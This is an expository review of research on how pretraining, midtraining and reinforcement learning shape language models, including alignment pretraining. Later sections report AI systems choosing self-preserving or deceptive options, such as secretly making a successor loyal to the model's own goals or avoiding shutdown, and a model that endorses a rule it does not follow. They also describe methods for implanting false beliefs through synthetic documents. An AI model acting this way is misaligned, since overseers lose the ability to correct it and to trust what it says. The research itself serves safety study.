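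Pretraining and reinforcement learning also differ greatly in how much information they supply. If a checker only marks answers right or wrong, each answer brings in at most one bit from outside the model, however long the answer is. For the 717,000 answers in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, that would be at most about 90 kilobytes, whereas pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens of text. Reinforcement learning can still change behaviour a great deal, because it mostly selects among things the model can already do.

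### Does order matter?

If all of training were Bayesian updating, order would make no difference, because each update multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the new evidence, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Order also makes no difference to the KL-penalised optimum. Training a model p₀ fully on reward r₁ and then on r₂, with a KL penalty of strength b tied to the model at the start of each round, gives a distribution proportional to p₀ · exp(r₁/b) · exp(r₂/b), and so does training in the reverse order.

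Real training doesn't work like this. In another experiment, *DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of using 400 billion tokens of code and 150 billion of mathematics with a model of 1.3 billion weights. One model trained on the code first and then the mathematics, and the other on both mixed together. GSM8K and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. Scores are in per cent:

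| Training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 5.9 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

The last two models were trained on the same amounts of code and mathematics, with the same next-token loss. The one trained on mathematics last was better at mathematics but had lost more than half of its programming ability. *DeepSeekMath* suggests that a model this small lacks the capacity to absorb both subjects at once, so the trade-off may be milder in larger models.

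The best share of code in the training mix also depended on when Liu and colleagues introduced it. When they added code after 12 billion tokens of pretraining, a mix with 80 per cent code gave the lowest loss on a later Python task. When they waited until 105 billion tokens, 80 per cent did much worse than 10 per cent, even though the 80 per cent mix included about 18 billion tokens of code instead of 2 billion.

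They explain the value of midtraining with a bound on forgetting. If J_old is the loss on the original text and J_new the loss on the new task, then fine-tuning raises J_old by at most

−η · Σ ∇J_old · ∇J_new + L · η · (J_new at the start − lowest possible J_new)

The sum runs over all the steps of fine-tuning, and L measures how sharply J_old can curve. Forgetting can therefore be large if the two gradients conflict along the way, or if the model starts far from a good solution. Midtraining on related text moves the starting point closer. In their model with 1 billion weights, midtraining on a mix with 20 per cent code lowered the loss on the Python task after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mix with mathematics did not change that loss. This fits the idea that midtraining is a bridge to one particular kind of task.

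Reinforcement learning also depends on the training that came before it. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models from random weights, each with 1 or 4 billion weights, and varied the amount of training in each phase. In one set, models with 1 billion weights had general pretraining on 160 billion tokens, some then trained on mathematical text, and all had instruction tuning on 100,000 solved problems. After tuning, the model without mathematical text solved 6.0 per cent of a set of school problems, while the model trained on 50 billion tokens of it solved 19.3 per cent.

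With replay shares of 3, 16 and 32 per cent, the scores were 16.2, 21.0 and 15.2. The differences between these scores may be mostly noise, but the jump from 6.0 is too large to be noise.

Without the extra mathematical text, reinforcement learning even made the tuned models worse on some measures, such as the share of problems they solved at least once in 16 attempts. With more mathematical text, reinforcement learning helped more. Too much instruction tuning reduced that benefit, and after many passes over the same 100,000 examples, reinforcement learning had little left to improve. Qi and colleagues varied the amounts of training rather than the order of the phases, but their results still show that the value of one phase depends on the others.

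Tu and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that midtraining is a distinct stage, with its own data, learning-rate schedule and sometimes changes to the network. They also note that developers use the word for quite different things, and that midtraining has the same objective as pretraining. These phases seem to be stages in the sense that a developer can't swap them freely, but each need not involve a different kind of learning. Developers choose where one stage ends and the next begins, and some of those choices may be poor.

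Song and colleagues tested whether removing the boundaries between stages helps. They trained models with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens of general text and a set of solved puzzles, then used reinforcement learning on new combinations of the puzzle steps. They trained some models on the solved puzzles in a separate phase, while for others they mixed the puzzles into the last part of pretraining and used them again during reinforcement learning.

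Before reinforcement learning, the best staged model was more accurate than any mixed one on puzzles of familiar size. Afterwards, the best mixed models were more accurate, including on puzzles larger than any in training. Mixing had also caused much less forgetting of general text. However, staged training gave better accuracy on familiar puzzles at intermediate compute budgets. The researchers also tried more mixed settings than staged ones, which gave mixing more chances to produce the best result.

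Even in the mixed runs, training used the model's own answers only after pretraining had produced a model that could write some correct ones. Song and colleagues also accept that adapting a finished model to a new task will still require a separate stage.

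## What knowledge and skills can later training add?

Later training can add both facts and skills to a model, though it changes the style of the model's answers much more easily. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training does little more than teach it which format to use with people.

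### A thousand examples

If the hypothesis is right, a few examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 requests and answers, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 of these examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote or picked the other 250. People then compared the model's answers with other models' answers to 300 new requests. They rated its answer as good or better in 43 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65 per cent of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

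Even the careful selection may not have been necessary. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues got better results, as judged by GPT-4 and PaLM 2, by training on the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* reports strong assistant behaviour from base models with a well-designed prompt and no further training.

But these tests mostly measured which answers a judge preferred. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. On new problems of that kind, the LIMA copy got 14.7 per cent right and the mathematics copy 46.5 per cent. Yet when GPT-4o judged the same answers, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4 per cent of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24 per cent. Formatting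 errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as the number of examples grew into the thousands.

This limits the hypothesis without refuting it, because the extra examples could be giving the model better access to skills it already had. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* offers a way to measure this. It defines the complexity of a task T, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program P that uses the model to reach a score of δ:

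C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

The program can contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. It stores text in compressed form, using the model's predictions, so a token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits.

A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3's score on the same kind of mathematics problems from under 30 per cent to 72.2 per cent. A few hundred bytes can't hold much mathematical instruction, so most of the skill must have been in the pretrained weights. The program's length doesn't include the work of finding it. Later training still seems to have added something. SmolLM3's best score was 58.4 per cent from the pretrained checkpoint and 82.8 per cent from the post-trained one, though post-training had included the benchmark's own training problems.

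Pretraining can also build abilities that don't show up in tests of the base model. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) took checkpoints from OLMo-1B's pretraining and fine-tuned them on several tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. The base model never got better at this task during pretraining, but after fine-tuning, later checkpoints did better than earlier ones.

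### New facts from questions and answers

Facts are a harder test of the hypothesis, since a model can't have already learned a fact that was missing from its training data. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) asked Google's PaLM 2-S thousands of factual questions. They classed a fact as unknown if the model answered incorrectly in all 170 attempts. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, with each fact written as one question and its answer.

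The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it began to get other questions wrong. A simple formula fitted its accuracy on new questions, in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the training examples are known and half are unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6 per cent when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 per cent once it has learned the unknown ones too. Gekhman and colleagues advised stopping training early or removing the unknown examples. They concluded that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts better.

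Most of this damage can be avoided. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B learned 8,000 new facts, its accuracy on facts it already knew fell by about 15 points. They added a KL penalty that kept the model close to an earlier copy of itself, which had learned the question format but none of the new facts. With the penalty, accuracy fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned the new facts almost as well.

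They traced the damage to interference between similar names. Training the model to place an invented city called Bergadena in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Even a million new facts about random strings of characters did almost no harm.

### Why varied documents work better

A model trained on a question-and-answer pair may learn to answer that question but still be unable to use the fact in other contexts, because the pair trains it to produce a few tokens after one particular sequence of words.

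Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote one biography of each, with six facts in a fixed order. They trained small models from random weights on the biographies, then fine-tuned them on questions about half the people. The models could recite the biographies, but they answered almost no questions correctly about the other half. Larger models and longer training didn't help.

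Accuracy rose sharply when the training data included several biographies of each person, either in different words or with the sentences shuffled. To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. When the biographies varied, the researchers could read a person's details from the activations at the person's name. When each person had only one biography, the details were spread over its other words, so the model couldn't retrieve them from a question that gave only the name. Mixing questions about some of the people into pretraining also worked. The model then answered questions about the others with 86.6 per cent accuracy, even with one biography per person.

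A developer with only a few documents can produce the variety artificially. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, started with 265 articles and short books, containing 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo listed the people, places and ideas in each one, then wrote about how pairs and triples of them were related, producing 455 million tokens, 350 times the original amount. After continued pretraining on these tokens, Llama 3 8B answered questions about the texts without seeing them. The training improved its accuracy 80 per cent as much as having the texts available would have. Accuracy was still rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Simple paraphrases gave much smaller gains, probably because they repeat the same connections in other words.

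### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used similar methods to implant false facts. They use the term "belief depth" for how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. For each of 24 false facts, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, about 20 million tokens, that treated the fact as true. These included news articles and textbook passages. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

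One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers tested for it in three ways:

- **Use.** They asked for things that depend on the fact indirectly, such as code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Pressure.** They told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. They also had it criticise a text that stated the fact, and had another model argue against it for four turns.
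- **Internal representation.** They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations, to tell true statements from false ones.

Putting the fact in a persuasive prompt made the model use it, but the model often dropped it under pressure. A method that edits selected weights directly did badly on nearly everything. Synthetic document training did much better, although the result depended on how plausible the fact was:

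| Kind of false fact | Example | Result of synthetic document training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held, and the strictest probes could not tell it from a true fact |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held, and the strictest probes missed three of five |
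| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held under pressure, but the strictest probes detected it |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed under pressure, and the strictest probes detected it |

The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called the law false when asked to criticise a text about it. Even if a probe can detect an implanted fact, the model may not treat that fact as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected that difference.

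Variety mattered here too. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but used fewer distinct prompts to write them, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Format mattered less, since synthetic conversations worked as well as documents, provided that the loss covered the user's words as well as the assistant's. So questions and answers can implant a fact well if they are numerous and varied enough. The more plausible facts began to take hold after 1 to 5 million tokens, which is tiny compared with pretraining but thousands of times longer than a single question and answer.

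### Does reinforcement learning create skills or select them?

With skills, the main dispute is about reinforcement learning. Since it can reward only answers that the model already writes, some researchers argue that it merely makes existing abilities more reliable. They test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a problem is right. If each answer has a probability p of being right, then

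pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems. After reinforcement learning, it has an 80 per cent chance on 70 of them and no chance on the other 30.

| Answers per problem | Base model solves | Model after reinforcement learning solves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 56% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems when it gets many attempts.

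According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yue and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this pattern in real models. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better on one attempt, but their base models often caught up when given enough attempts. Because more attempts make a lucky guess more likely, Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind a sample of the base models' correct answers.

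Qu also cites contrary results. Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, which improved pass@k even at high k. When they did instruction tuning first, reinforcement learning mostly narrowed the range of answers. Part of the limit that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from the training before reinforcement learning. In Cursor's much larger run for Composer 2, both the average attempt and the best of several improved, though base models usually need far more attempts than that to catch up with models trained by reinforcement learning.

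Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught models two functions, f and g, separately. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compute f(g(x)), which they had not seen in training, and they could use the new skill in other settings. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) found that the gains depended on whether the tasks were near the limit of what the model could already do.

Qu proposes that both sides are right about different starting points, which can be distinguished by measuring how often the model already produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each step alone. If both are high, reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more reliable. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to combine them. If it can't do the steps, it needs other training first.

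To test this, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, so 48213 becomes 82134. G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, in per cent:

| Training before reinforcement learning | pass@1 before | pass@64 before | pass@1 after | pass@64 after |
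|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 | 18.0 | 45.2 | 48.2 |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 | 89.3 | 98.8 | 100 |

The second model performed each operation perfectly but never combined them correctly, so it earned no rewards and learned nothing. A hundred examples that combined the operations were enough to change that. The third model's pass@64 then rose from 18 to 48 per cent, so reinforcement learning did more than make the model reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

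After learning F and G separately, Gemma-3-1B solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each, but reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 to 47.6 per cent. Qu found that, before reinforcement learning, the model could solve only 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Selecting right answers to a few problems can therefore teach a model to solve others, so the distinction between creating and selecting skills is less sharp than it appears in the dispute.

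Of the two measurements Qu proposed, how often a model produced complete solutions predicted well whether it would improve with reinforcement learning. Measuring how well it did each step separately was less useful. Some models that had learned F alone and then 300 combined examples still failed almost completely at G by itself, yet they improved a good deal with reinforcement learning. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that measuring the steps improves the prediction.

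### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

In OctoThinker, Wang and colleagues used continued pretraining to do for Llama what the combined examples did in Qu's experiment. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B on 20 billion tokens from different collections of mathematical web pages. Reinforcement learning then worked well on the copy trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but the copy trained on FineMath-4plus gained little and still jumped to an answer and repeated itself. Adding long worked solutions brought further gains but made reinforcement learning unstable, so they had to change the prompt and raise the length limit gradually.

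The base model's test scores didn't fully predict how well it would do after reinforcement learning. In a longer run, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion tokens scored about the same as base models, but the later one did better after reinforcement learning. A developer who chose a checkpoint by its base score could have stopped training too early.

OctoThinker doesn't show how much of the final skill came from reinforcement learning, though. In the version that caught up with Qwen, about 30 per cent of the last 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining came from long worked solutions, many written by stronger reasoning models. Continued pretraining may have taught Llama to reason this way, and reinforcement learning may only have made that reasoning reliable.

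The controlled experiments used small models and problems with known steps. They explain how reinforcement learning can add skills in one case and only sharpen existing ones in another, but they don't establish a limit on what models can learn from much larger runs.

### How much of the network has to change

Learning a format and learning facts seem to require changes to different weights. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained only one of these parts at a time in their question-answering experiment and got these accuracies, in per cent:

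| Weights trained | New facts | Known facts in the training data | Other known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0 | 94.6 | 93.1 |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| All | 94.6 | 99.0 | 78.0 |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9 | 95.8 |

When only the attention weights were trained, the model learned how to answer but learned almost none of the new facts, and it forgot little. Training only the feed-forward weights gave nearly the same result as training the whole network, including the forgetting. Developers could therefore train only the attention weights when they want a new format and no new facts, though the answers may be somewhat worse. On ordinary instruction data, training only the attention weights raised the rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers from 38.8 to 47.2 per cent, while training all the weights raised it to 50.5 per cent.

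*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) separates superficial knowledge from the rest by training only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into token probabilities. This isn't enough for mathematical reasoning. But the pretrained weights can contain a skill that isn't accessible through the output layer, so failing this test doesn't prove that later training created the skill.

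A very simple change can be enough to implant a fact. Slocum and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + A · B

If W has 8,192 rows and columns, it contains about 67 million weights. With rank 64, A has 64 columns and B has 64 rows, and together they contain about 1 million numbers. With rank 1, they contain 16,384. Rank 1 worked much worse than rank 64 after one pass through the documents, but after ten passes it also implanted the facts strongly. Even with rank 1, the product of A and B can alter all 67 million weights, so a simple change need not be confined to a small part of the network.

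The number of altered weights is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* discusses a method that compresses the difference between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per weight, with little loss of performance. For a model with 3 billion weights, the compressed difference is still about 3 billion bits, while the mathematics problems used to train SmolLM3 in the paper's experiments take up only about 30 million bits.

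## Does behavioural training work better early or late?

Developers usually shape a model's behaviour in post-training. If good behaviour had to be trained in from the start, a developer who disliked an existing model's behaviour would have to train a new model. In the most direct comparison so far, documents about well-behaved AI systems worked about as well when they were added in a final billion tokens as when they were included throughout pretraining. Experiments with smaller models give some reasons to start earlier, but in most of them the models that started earlier also saw more of the data.

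### Preferences during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained language models for preferred behaviour from the first token. The models had 124 million weights and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The researchers wanted models that avoid offensive text, don't reveal personal details such as email addresses, and write Python code in the standard style. They used automatic scorers in place of human judges.

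The method that worked best overall was conditional training. A scorer gives each sentence or line of code x a reward R(x). The training program then puts a marker c in front of it, "good" if R(x) is at least some threshold and "bad" if it isn't, and trains on everything with the ordinary next-token loss:

−log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …)

To use the model, a developer starts the text with the "good" marker. The model has still learned from the bad text, but it has learned to produce such text after the other marker. The average score for offensive language was 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with conditional training, about a thirteenth as high. Removing the bad text also worked well, but it reduced general ability more on two of the three goals.

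Korbak and colleagues then introduced the markers for only the last half or the last tenth of the tokens, and retuned the learning rate for each run. For personal details, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout, 0.0018 with them in the last half and 0.0023 with them in the last tenth. The model trained with markers throughout also better resisted prompts designed to make it fail. An attacker needed ten rounds of searching for such prompts to bring it to the score that a model given markers late reached after one round.

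We can't attribute the early model's apparent advantage to timing alone, because it also saw twice as much marked text as one late model and ten times as much as the other. Korbak and colleagues themselves link the result to the quantity of feedback.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to a model with 1.7 billion weights. A classifier scored web text for harmfulness, and Llama 3.1 8B rewrote harmful passages to explain their dangers, producing over 100 billion tokens. The researchers turned the worst passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a tag into harmful text, so that a program could later steer the model away from continuations likely to contain the tag. Attempts to get harmful output succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time with ordinary pretraining and 8.4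 per cent with the new data. All these changes began at the start of pretraining, so the result doesn't show whether an early start was necessary.

### Documents about AI systems

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this writing makes a model behave worse. They compared models with 6.9 billion weights whose training data differed only in the material about AI. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

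One model was trained on the ordinary data. For another, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove text about AI, which took out 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data, and replaced it with other text from the same source. The remaining two were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1 per cent of machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the AI doing what its developers and users would want, and the other's showed it failing to do so. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, science fiction and so on, and usually discussed why the AI had not chosen the alternative.

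The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, a model designing its own successor can either give the successor the goals in the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The worse option always has some practical appeal, such as gaining more resources or avoiding shutdown. Each model answered in eight formats, with the options in both orders.

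The researchers had written documents for 2,671 of the questions, an average of about 2,800 of each kind per question. They wrote none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the worse option, in per cent:

| Material about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, matched | After post-training, textbook |
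|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| Removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Negative documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Positive documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |

Adding positive documents lowered the rate much more than removing everything about AI. A model that has read almost nothing about AI systems may simply have little idea how one should behave. (Developers also filter pretraining data to keep dangerous technical knowledge out of a model, which is a different aim.)

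Every model received the same post-training, which consisted of instruction tuning on about 4 billion tokens and preference optimisation on about 260,000 pairs of answers. This narrowed the differences between the models but didn't remove them. When the instructions also told the model that it was helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the worse option 9.3 per cent of the time, and the ordinary model chose it 33.5 per cent of the time.

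The positive model got slightly worse during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety examples, which were mostly about refusing dangerous or offensive requests and had little to do with deception or seizing power.

### Throughout, in midtraining or at the end

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents later. In some models they used them only in midtraining, where they made up about 1 per cent of the tokens. In others they took the finished base model and continued pretraining for 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic documents and half replayed from midtraining. These are the results on the matched questions:

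| Documents | When the model saw them | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 |
| Positive | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 |
| Positive | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 |
| Positive | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 |
| Negative | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 |
| Negative | Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 |
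| Negative | Continued pretraining | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 |

Among the base models, later documents had a stronger effect in both directions. After post-training, positive documents throughout pretraining gave 13.2 per cent, only 2 points better than the 15.2 per cent from continued pretraining, even though this time the early model had seen eleven times as many synthetic tokens. Starting late was therefore far more efficient per document.

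However, the late gains faded more in post-training. The rate rose by 4 points in the model that had seen positive documents throughout and by about 14 in the one that had seen them at the end. Many current models have much longer post-training, including reinforcement learning, and the late model might fall well behind after training like that.

It is unclear why midtraining did so much worse than continued pretraining with the same documents. One possible reason is that the documents were more concentrated in continued pretraining, where text about AI systems behaving well made up half of the data and came right before post-training.

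When the negative documents were spread throughout pretraining, the finished model did better than the ordinary one, but when they were added late, it did worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the early model's rate had already dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, while it was still being trained on negative documents as often as before, and they have no explanation for that drop.

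Adding the documents early worked only slightly better than adding them late, so a developer who wants this behaviour can download a base model and add them at the end, without training from random weights. A full run at this size took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the price Tice and colleagues assume. Training on a billion extra tokens is about 1/550 of the base model's training and would cost less than $100.

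They do need a base model, though. All of the late documents came before post-training, so the developer would have to repeat post-training. The experiment didn't test adding the documents to a finished assistant.

Late insertion also did no more damage to general ability than including positive documents throughout. The average score on seven benchmarks was 49 per cent for the ordinary model, 45 per cent for the model with positive documents throughout, and 47 per cent for the models with either kind of late insertion.

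### Starting partway through pretraining

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, varied when the data from *Safety Pretraining* was introduced. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. One model trained with the rewritten passages, refusals and tags from the beginning. Others trained only on text that the classifier rated safe for the first 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens, before the new data was introduced. The last model trained only on safe text throughout.

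They also generated text in two ways. Ordinary sampling picks each token at random from the ten most likely ones. SafeBeam keeps ten candidate continuations and repeatedly drops the half most likely to be followed by the harmfulness tag.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60% | 0% |
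| After further fine-tuning on school mathematics | About 20% | 0% |
| Against text optimised to break the model's refusals | Little difference | 20 or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on the model giving the tag a high probability whenever harmful text is likely. A model that has seen the tag since the start has had more practice at this. A simple classifier could also separate safe from harmful text more cleanly using the activations of models with an earlier start, which supports this explanation. Ordinary sampling doesn't use the tag. For that case, Sam and colleagues suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. Their suggestion is a guess, and the last row of the table doesn't fit either explanation well.

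The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model under ordinary sampling. So a developer can't get the same benefit just by removing harmful material, which agrees with what Tice and colleagues found for text about AI.

An earlier start again meant more of the special data. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with the most of it weren't always the safest, so quantity alone can't explain the results. This is reasonable, but they seem to have pretrained only one model for each combination of starting point and data set, so chance differences between runs could also make an intermediate starting point look best.

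Even the latest start here left 240 billion tokens of pretraining, which is very different from training on 1 billion tokens at the end. These results are more useful to a developer who has a checkpoint from the middle of pretraining and could continue from it instead of starting again. An ordinary checkpoint wouldn't quite reproduce the experiment, though, because its earlier training would have included unsafe text.

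### A benefit that appears only after more training

Including data early in training may make a model forget less of it during later fine-tuning, an advantage that tests of the finished model miss. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 135 million weights on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in varying amounts of text about music. They then trained every model on the music text until it stopped improving, by which point the models were about equally good at it. When they fine-tuned all the models on chemistry, those that had seen more music text in pretraining forgot less of what they had learned from it.

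Feng and colleagues also fixed the total amount of music text, so using more in pretraining left less for post-training. Using more of it in pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the later fine-tuning on chemistry. Only the timing of the music text differs in this comparison, which Korbak and colleagues' experiment lacked. Feng and colleagues conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. But they also report that retention kept improving as the pretraining share rose, so a mixed split seems best mainly for a developer who cares about performance both before and after the later fine-tuning.

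They explain the result with the same kind of two-layer linear network that Springer and colleagues used. In such a network, the strength of a feature is a product of two weights, w₁ · w₂. If the right strength is β, the loss for that feature is ½(w₁w₂ − β)², and the gradient for w₁ is

(w₁w₂ − β) · w₂

If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero and the feature never develops. A feature that matters only for music has no strength in ordinary web text. If a share a of the pretraining data is music, the feature's strength becomes aβ, where β is its strength in music data, and that may be enough for the network to learn it. If so, post-training can build on that feature, and later fine-tuning on chemistry doesn't disturb it. Without the early music, post-training has to alter features that chemistry also uses, and fine-tuning on chemistry changes them back.

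The pattern also held when Feng and colleagues used instruction data instead of music, and in models with 1 billion weights. But they measured the loss on held-out text and didn't test reinforcement learning or anything like honesty. Tice and colleagues looked for a similar effect by fine-tuning their own models on about 730 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python. The models mostly kept the rates they had after post-training, whatever their pretraining data, so early documents had no special advantage in this test.

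### Timing, content or chance

An early draft of *Alignment Pretraining* compared an ordinary model with one trained on filtered data plus positive documents, so the comparison changed two things at once. A critic asked what would happen if the researchers took an ordinary pretrained model, trained it on the same number and kind of documents, and only then did post-training. The continued pretraining runs come close to that experiment, and they suggest that most of the effect comes from the content of the documents. But they don't match the number of documents, so nobody has yet measured the effect of timing alone at this size.

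The researchers also replied that later training tends to erode what came just before it, so a developer may prefer to save the last part of training for skills. They hope, but haven't tested, that a model with good tendencies at the start of post-training is less likely to pick up a bad goal and protect it from further training.

If content matters, the benefit may come only from content that closely resembles the test. Tice and colleagues concede that this similarity may be the main reason their documents did so well. Their long fictional stories about kind and reliable AI characters worked much less well, but these were mostly plot and scenery and may just have contained too little about AI behaviour. The large improvement on the textbook questions is some evidence of wider learning, but those questions have the same two-option form and cover similar dangers.

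Each row of their tables also rests on a single pretraining run, and the published error bars cover only the wording of the questions. A fall from 45 to 9 per cent is too large to dismiss as chance, especially as the late runs show it too. The gap between 13.2 and 15.2 per cent could be chance. When Tice and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered pretraining data, the order reversed, with 15.6 per cent for documents throughout and 11.9 per cent for continued pretraining. This suggests that the two methods did about equally well.

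The early draft reported that harmless fine-tuning undid post-training in some models but not in those with good pretraining data. This pattern disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with far more fine-tuning data.

### What a multiple-choice test can show

Choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task. Tice and colleagues accept this and point out that models of their size can't do realistic long tasks. They did check that the test responds to bad behaviour. After they fine-tuned models on harmful medical, financial or sporting advice, which is known to make models behave badly in unrelated situations, the models chose the worse option much more often. (Positive documents in pretraining gave no consistent protection against this.)

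The finished seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which didn't have these documents added, chose the worse option on 15.2 per cent of the matched questions, the same rate as the model given positive documents late in training. This suggests that a developer can reach a similar score without the documents. It doesn't show that they were useless, because Olmo 3 also had far more pretraining and fuller post-training.

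A model's statements about its behaviour can also differ from what it does. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained models on invented documents about AI clerks who assign crews to trading voyages according to a charter, whatever the cost. They then fine-tuned one model of about 110 billion weights on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. They fine-tuned another copy with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favoured the lowest price over the charter, and it followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. Both copies described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation.

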